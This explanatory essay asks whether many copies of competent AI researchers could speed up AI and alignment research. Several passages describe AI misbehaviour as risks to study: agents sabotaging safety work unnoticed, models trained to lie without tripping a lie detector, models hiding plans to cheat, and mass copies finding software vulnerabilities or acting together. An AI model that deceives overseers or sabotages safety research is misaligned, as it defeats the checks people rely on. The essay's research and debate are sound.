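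In September, Anthropic announced that Claude had helped to discover a novel enzyme system, and a similar dispute followed. The New York Times reported that a group in Copenhagen said it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may still have contributed, but the discovery is poor evidence of what agents can do without human researchers to start them off.

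In August OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all produced by an early version of Astra. One was a proof that nonsofic groups exist. A group is a mathematical description of symmetry, and it is sofic if rearrangements of finite sets can approximate it well. In Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say*, the mathematician Francesco Fournier-Facio argues that two recent papers by people had already brought the problem closer to a solution. He thinks OpenAI's mathematicians tried to give proper credit in their paper, but that the company's publicity did not.

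The same proof provides a small test of whether many copies of a weaker model can replace a stronger one. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, the blogger thezvi relays a report that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable, both weaker than Astra, have since proved the result in their ordinary chat interfaces. He concludes that often the only obstacle is asking the right question and letting the model work on it. If he is right, enough copies of the weaker models could have found the proof first by trying every open problem. But whoever set up the later attempts knew that a proof existed and which way the answer went, and the models may have seen the published argument.

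### Agents that do AI research

Machine-learning research has benchmarks instead of proof checkers. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues built research agents from Claude Opus 4.8 and gave each one a known fault in a language model to correct. The ten faults included deception, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and obeying prompts designed to bypass the model's safety training. Each agent proposed a way to retrain the model, measured the effect on a set of benchmarks, and used the result to improve its next proposal. It also had to preserve the model's general abilities.

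The methods the agents found greatly reduced the faults. The methods also worked on a benchmark the agents had not used, in audits that tested the model over long conversations, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. This makes it less likely that the agents had merely learned to score well on particular tests.

Chen and colleagues then compared the agents with 28 human researchers, who had worked in AI safety for an average of 2.5 years. The agents' best methods could outperform the human ones. But each person had up to eight hours to develop a single idea, and submitted it without the rounds of testing and revision that the agents had. If an agent tests 100 of its own ideas reliably and keeps the best, that idea will on average be 2.5 standard deviations better than the agent's typical idea. An agent with the same ability as the people would therefore win easily.

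For a developer this advantage is real, because copies can test many ideas without tiring. It supports the claim that many competent attempts are valuable wherever a good test exists. It does not show that the agents have better ideas than people do, and researchers with 2.5 years' experience are not the exceptional people the copies would have to replace. The word "well-characterized" in the title also matters, because somebody had already identified each fault and built a way to measure it, which is often the harder part of the research.

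Agents have done worse without such a measure. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions of two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. The agents did all of the engineering, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol had much the same outcome. Two cases are very few, and researchers who have answered a question themselves may judge other answers harshly. Still, the same model that did so well with benchmarks did badly when it had to decide what would count as a good answer. This fits the finding that models are weak judges of research proposals.

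### Has research inside AI companies become faster?

The companies that build these agents are also their heaviest users, so any large effect of running many agents should appear there first. One Anthropic platform runs about 30,000 agents at a time. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, the company estimated that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. People still supervise this work. The exact figure is uncertain because Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, but measurement error alone is unlikely to explain a rise of that size.

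Anthropic has not, however, reported a sustained doubling of progress that it attributes to AI. Amdahl's law makes this less surprising. If Claude did its 26% of the work instantly and everything else took as long as before, research would go only 1.35 times as fast. To double the pace, Claude would have to do half of the work instantly. Agents also speed up some tasks that people lead, which would raise the speedup, but Claude's share still takes time and supervision, which lowers it.

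If Anthropic had 1,000 human researchers and each of the 30,000 agents did as much as one more, the workforce would be 31 times as large. Even with a λ of 0.3, which is low by forecasters' standards, progress would be about 2.8 times as fast. The company has reported no such jump, so either the average agent does much less than a researcher or something else is limiting progress, such as a shortage of chips for experiments. Many of the agents are probably doing small jobs that wouldn't count as a researcher's work, like running tests or correcting a few lines of code.

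## Would such a workforce be enough for AI alignment research?

People most often propose a workforce of copied researchers as a way to solve AI alignment before somebody builds an AI far more capable than any person. A developer would build AI researchers at about human level, make sure they are trustworthy, and run enough of them to work out how to align the next, stronger systems.

### The plan

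In 2022 Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, proposed a "minimal viable product" for alignment, an AI system aligned well enough to speed up alignment research. He argued that people may never find a complete solution by themselves, but may not need to if they can build such a system. It needn't be smarter than the best human experts, because it can work faster and try more things in parallel. Leike asked what the best of 100 alignment ideas from a future language model would look like, and then the best of a million. He thought a lack of talented people was the main limit on the field, and that such a system would let an organisation make progress by buying computing power instead.

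OpenAI adopted the plan in July 2023. AXRP's *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes a new team that gave itself four years to build a trustworthy human-level alignment researcher and use it to solve the rest of the problem. OpenAI dissolved the team within a year, and Leike moved to Anthropic, where the idea is still current. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues write that a shortage of human researchers limits progress on alignment. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike says the problem increasingly looks solvable. He hopes to put thousands of researcher-years into it within a few months. Ten thousand copies working around the clock at human speed would do about 11,000 working years of research in three months.

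The philosopher Joe Carlsmith gives a good argument for using AI researchers in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* (2025). If people could work out how to build an aligned superintelligence without AI help, they could also build an aligned AI researcher, which is no harder. The AI researcher could then help with the rest. So this approach works whenever people could have succeeded alone, and it may work when they couldn't.

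But Carlsmith describes an AI at least as good as the top human experts at every intellectual task in alignment research. His argument doesn't cover copies of a median researcher. If humans would have succeeded at alignment only because of a few exceptional researchers, a million median copies might not succeed without them.

### Why numbers might be enough

Carl Shulman, who studies the long-term effects of AI, argued in a 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast that many more workers would help alignment research. He estimated that a few hundred people were working to prevent an AI catastrophe, while tens of thousands were making AI more capable. Alignment received less than 1% of the total effort. He said raising its share to 10% or 50% would be an enormous increase, even if the new workers did only "the obvious things that we should have done". 11,000 working years equals more than 35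 years of work by a field of 300 people.

One of Shulman's examples is a lie detector for AI. Researchers build a detector that reads a model's internal activity, then train the model to state falsehoods without setting it off. If the model succeeds, they know the detector is unreliable and can try another design. Competent copies could run a great many such trials, and everyone could see the results.

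The host asked whether any number of "sub-Einsteins" with an IQ of about 110 could have found general relativity. Shulman replied that scientific output seems to rise exponentially with ability, but that there is no sharp cut-off at which a group ten or a hundred times as large can't match an abler person. If each standard deviation of ability is worth tripling the number of people, as in one forecaster's illustration, 81 people would match someone four standard deviations better, and ten thousand copies would match over 100 such people. Shulman also thought ability matters less in machine learning than in theoretical physics, because experiments and engineering count for more.

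This evidence doesn't quite support his conclusion. A correlation between ability and output shows how much people of different ability tend to produce, but not that 81 weaker people would together have produced the stronger one's best work. Shulman accepted that below some level of ability, people forget a field's skills faster than they can learn them. A competent researcher is clearly above that level for today's alignment research, but perhaps not for the work the field needs next.

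Supporters of Shulman's view also point out that alignment research made more progress between 2022 and 2024, when it had many more people, than between 2005 and 2015. However, the later researchers also had capable language models to experiment on, so it's hard to say how much the extra people contributed.

### Work that can't be hurried

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on alignment, thinks adding people would soon stop speeding up the research. He imagined that aligning a human-level AI takes 1,000 person-years of research. Nine hundred of these can be split into five-year pieces, which 180 people working in parallel can finish in five years. The other 100 form four pieces that each take 25 years, because each step within a piece depends on the one before. The project then takes at least 25 years, however many people join.

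Soares expects research on how models behave to divide well among many people, but he expects theoretical work on what minds and goals are to divide badly. He compares the theoretical work to general relativity and to Alexander Grothendieck's rebuilding of algebraic geometry. He thinks such work usually requires someone to withdraw for several years and rethink the basic concepts. A field may even have to wait for a new generation that learns the old concepts well enough to see their flaws and is young enough to replace them.

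Soares made up the numbers for illustration, and he was writing about human researchers. Copies that think 50 times faster than people could do 25 years of pure thought in six months. A developer might also produce a new generation in months by training a new model, although that model would learn the old concepts from its training data and might be no more likely to drop them.

Speed makes up for a lack of time, but Soares's examples are exceptional people. If the slow theoretical parts of alignment research need someone like Grothendieck as well as 25 years, fast copies of competent researchers could do 25 years of work without finding the right concepts.

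### Do separate visions add up?

Soares also argues that alignment researchers' efforts don't "stack". If they did, a team with four times as many able researchers would finish in about a quarter of the time. He had tried several ways to get people who could each lead research to pursue the same direction, but none worked. In a deliberately crude example, he supposed that every leader's approach would succeed after 30 years of study, in which case recruiting more leaders would not bring success any sooner.

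Readers objected to the fixed 30 years. If an approach takes 30 years on average but is equally likely to succeed at any moment, the first success among 100 independent approaches comes in under four months on average. Another reader noted that each approach probably needs some minimum time. If that minimum is ten years and the average is still 30, the first success takes 10.2 years on average.

Most approaches probably lead nowhere, which is a good reason to try many of them. But if there is an even chance that they all rest on the same false assumption, no number of approaches can raise the chance of success above 50%. Copies of one model seem especially likely to share assumptions, since their research ideas have so far covered a narrow range.

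Copies may be better than people at working together on one approach. One reader partly blamed the field's culture for how little researchers build on each other's work, since people enjoy developing their own ideas and get more recognition for them. A developer can assign copies to somebody else's idea, and can duplicate any copy that already understands it well.

### Does alignment need rare people?

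Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute where Soares works, has long thought that alignment is beyond ordinary researchers. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* (2008), he recalls trying to explain to an eager volunteer that the man had no hope of contributing. The volunteer replied that if someone with a master's degree in chemistry wasn't intelligent enough, Yudkowsky would struggle to find help.

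Yudkowsky found that most people at conferences on human-level AI were above-average scientists, but well below the leading names in the wider field. He did not consider them dangerous individually. But he thought that as a "mob" they might eventually build such an AI by sharing and extending their lucky successes, with about as much precise control over the result as natural selection had over humans.

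Yudkowsky accepts that many competent people might build a powerful AI, but doubts that they could control it. He could be right if gains in safety are harder to recognize than gains in capability. His evidence was mostly his impression of the people he met, including a project leader who turned out to be a creationist. Companies have since built very capable models largely by trial and error, as he feared, but they have also used similar methods to make those models fairly well behaved.

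Some alignment researchers have become more optimistic as a result. *No, alignment isn’t solved* (Transformer, 2026) reports that Adrià Garriga-Alonso left his safety job because he thinks current methods will be enough. One of his reasons is that researchers can fail many times and learn from it. If he is right, competent researchers can probably do the remaining work. But Leike told Transformer that the field is still working "on easy mode", because models aren't really superhuman yet. Success with today's models is therefore weak evidence of how able researchers must be to align a superhuman one.

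Readers of Yudkowsky's essay disagreed about how much ability matters. One thought that 50 people with just enough ability for a master's in chemistry would be more useful than one Yudkowsky, because most innovation is gradual. Another would not be surprised if the best programmers were 50 times as productive as the weakest, but thought that four geniuses with 200 passable assistants would do better than six geniuses. Assisting exceptional people is probably the most realistic use of competent copies, since the field already has some who could direct them. But a few human directors could read only a tiny share of what 10,000 copies produced.

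### Which parts could competent copies do?

Carlsmith sorts research by how people evaluate it:

| Kind of work | Example from alignment | How people check it |
|---|---|---|
| Improving a measured number | Making a model flatter its users less often | Run the same test again |
| Experimental science | Finding out whether training a model not to write down plans to cheat stops the cheating or only hides it | Repeat the experiment and test its predictions |
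| Conceptual research | Defining what makes a system an agent | Think and argue about it |

Copies are best suited to measurement and experiments, because these divide into many separate trials. On one such task, nine copies of Claude closed 97% of a performance gap, compared with 23% for two human researchers, although The Decoder reports that the copies' gain vanished in production. Conceptual research is harder to divide and to check.

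General relativity was not conceptual research by Carlsmith's definition, because physicists could test it with mathematics and observation. The need for rare ability is therefore a separate obstacle from the difficulty of checking answers. Competent copies might never think of the answer to a problem even if they could check it, and they might solve another problem without anyone being able to tell.

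Carlsmith expects that making superintelligence safe will require conceptual research, but he is cautiously optimistic that mostly experimental work could produce an AI researcher good enough to do that research. Copies could test methods of supervising AI by trying them on questions whose answers are already known. For instance, a developer could leave recent string theory results out of an AI's training data, then see whether physicists from other fields could use that AI to reproduce those results. If a method kept passing such tests, people would have some reason to trust it on open questions.

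Even many competent copies might be unable to judge a very original idea about alignment. Carlsmith similarly doubts that a giant team of average online gig workers could evaluate new research in string theory, even if they divided up the task and listened to AIs debate it.

### When nobody can check the answer

Leike told the careers charity 80,000 Hours that evaluating work is easier than producing it for many tasks, including alignment research. Readers of his original proposal, *A minimal viable product for alignment*, mostly debated this claim online. One reader supposed that 2²⁰⁰ proposals would persuade a human reviewer and that 2¹⁰⁰ of them are correct, so an AI that chose among the persuasive ones at random would be right about once in 10³⁰ tries. Another replied that the same calculation would apply to human researchers, whose persuasive proposals are right far more often than that.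 Presumably this is because people are usually trying to find the truth as well as to persuade.

A third reader suggested that an AI which only imitated existing alignment research would avoid this problem, since nobody would have trained it to impress reviewers. That is a real advantage, but choosing the best of a million ideas partly loses it. An idea may look best to a reviewer because of a flaw the reviewer can't see, and a larger pool is likely to contain more such ideas. Adding copies without improving the reviewer could therefore make the chosen idea more convincing but no more reliable.

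Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) at the UK's AI Security Institute think the same thing could happen to a whole research programme. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* argues that automated researchers could produce a convincing but disastrously wrong assessment that a new model is safe, even if none of them is trying to deceive anyone.

One reason such a workforce might not be enough is that many studies can share the same mistake. Suppose a developer runs ten safety studies on a dangerous model, and each has an even chance of missing the danger. If the studies are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is about one in 1,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rely on a false assumption that makes them miss the danger, the chance rises to about one in ten. Running another 1,000 studies on the same assumption would hardly reduce it. Bowkis and colleagues expect AI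 researchers to share more errors than human researchers do, because they have the same parameters and training.

The copies may also make mistakes that human reviewers wouldn't think to look for. For example, an AI researcher might save a test for secret plotting in a file called "scheming_test.py", which would reveal the test's purpose to the model being tested. Reviewers under pressure to read a huge volume of work are even less likely to notice these mistakes.

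In most sciences, later research eventually exposes a mistake, but in alignment, a developer might release a dangerous system before that happens. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that AI researchers could periodically condense a large body of work into a few new studies that people have time to check. They would score these studies by how well another AI could use them to predict the original conclusions. This would save reviewers a lot of reading, but if the original conclusions shared an error, studies that scored well would reproduce it.

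### The same copies could build stronger AI

Leike acknowledged in 2022 that an AI able to do alignment experiments would probably be able to do machine-learning research in general. If a company had 1,000 times as many alignment researchers and 1,000 times as many capabilities researchers, alignment's share of the effort would stay the same. But alignment would fall behind if its work were harder to divide among researchers than capabilities work. If, for example, the parallelisation exponent (λ) were 0.3 for alignment and 0.5 for capabilities, alignment research would go about eight times as fast and capabilities research about 32 times as fast.

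A failed attempt to make AI more capable usually wastes only time and money, but the consequences of wrongly judging an AI to be safe may be impossible to undo. Alignment researchers therefore have to check their work more carefully, which slows them down further.

A developer can give alignment a larger share of the copies. Shulman told the Dwarkesh Podcast that governments might require companies to spend 50% or even 90% of their AI budgets on alignment. He later told 80,000 Hours that having two years rather than two months to align AI once it can automate its own improvement could make an enormous difference. If Soares is right that alignment needs slow theoretical work, extra time may help more than extra copies.

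The plan also depends on AI becoming useful for alignment before it becomes dangerous. According to a commenter on *A minimal viable product for alignment*, Yudkowsky believes that any AI smart enough to help with alignment will already be trying to kill people, but has never really explained why. Anthropic warns of a related risk, that AI systems used as researchers might sabotage the work without anyone noticing if they wanted to. This is a reason to prefer competent imitation learners to the most able AI available, even if progress is slower.

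### Would a million safe copies be safe together?

A copy that behaves well on its own may not be safe in large numbers. If a copy does something harmful once in a million hours of work, a single copy would do so about once in 114 years, but a million copies would do so about once an hour. People can plan for such occasional failures, but the copies might also act together in ways that no test of a single copy would reveal.

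Some critics of Leike's plan cite computer security, where a human-level AI might find one serious software vulnerability every two months. Ten thousand copies at 50 times human speed would find over 8,000 a day, if they never found the same one twice. The argument that imitation is safe is inconclusive because it relies on how individual people behave. Organised groups have often taken control of countries, and no training data show what a million fast copies of one person would do.

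A defender of the plan replied that ten copies of GPT-3 are less dangerous than one GPT-4, because extra copies do more work but not much better work. If that is generally true, it is also a reason to doubt that competent copies can replace exceptional alignment researchers. Adding copies might even increase the danger faster than the benefit, because looking for vulnerabilities is easy to divide and check, while conceptual alignment research is not.

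Shulman would rather use many smaller, less intelligent models that each work separately on a small part of the problem. This would make it harder for any one model to build something like Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, alongside its assigned work. He acknowledges that dividing the work this way would slow the research down. It would also stop the models from sharing discoveries, and none of them could spend years thinking about the whole problem, as Soares believes somebody must.
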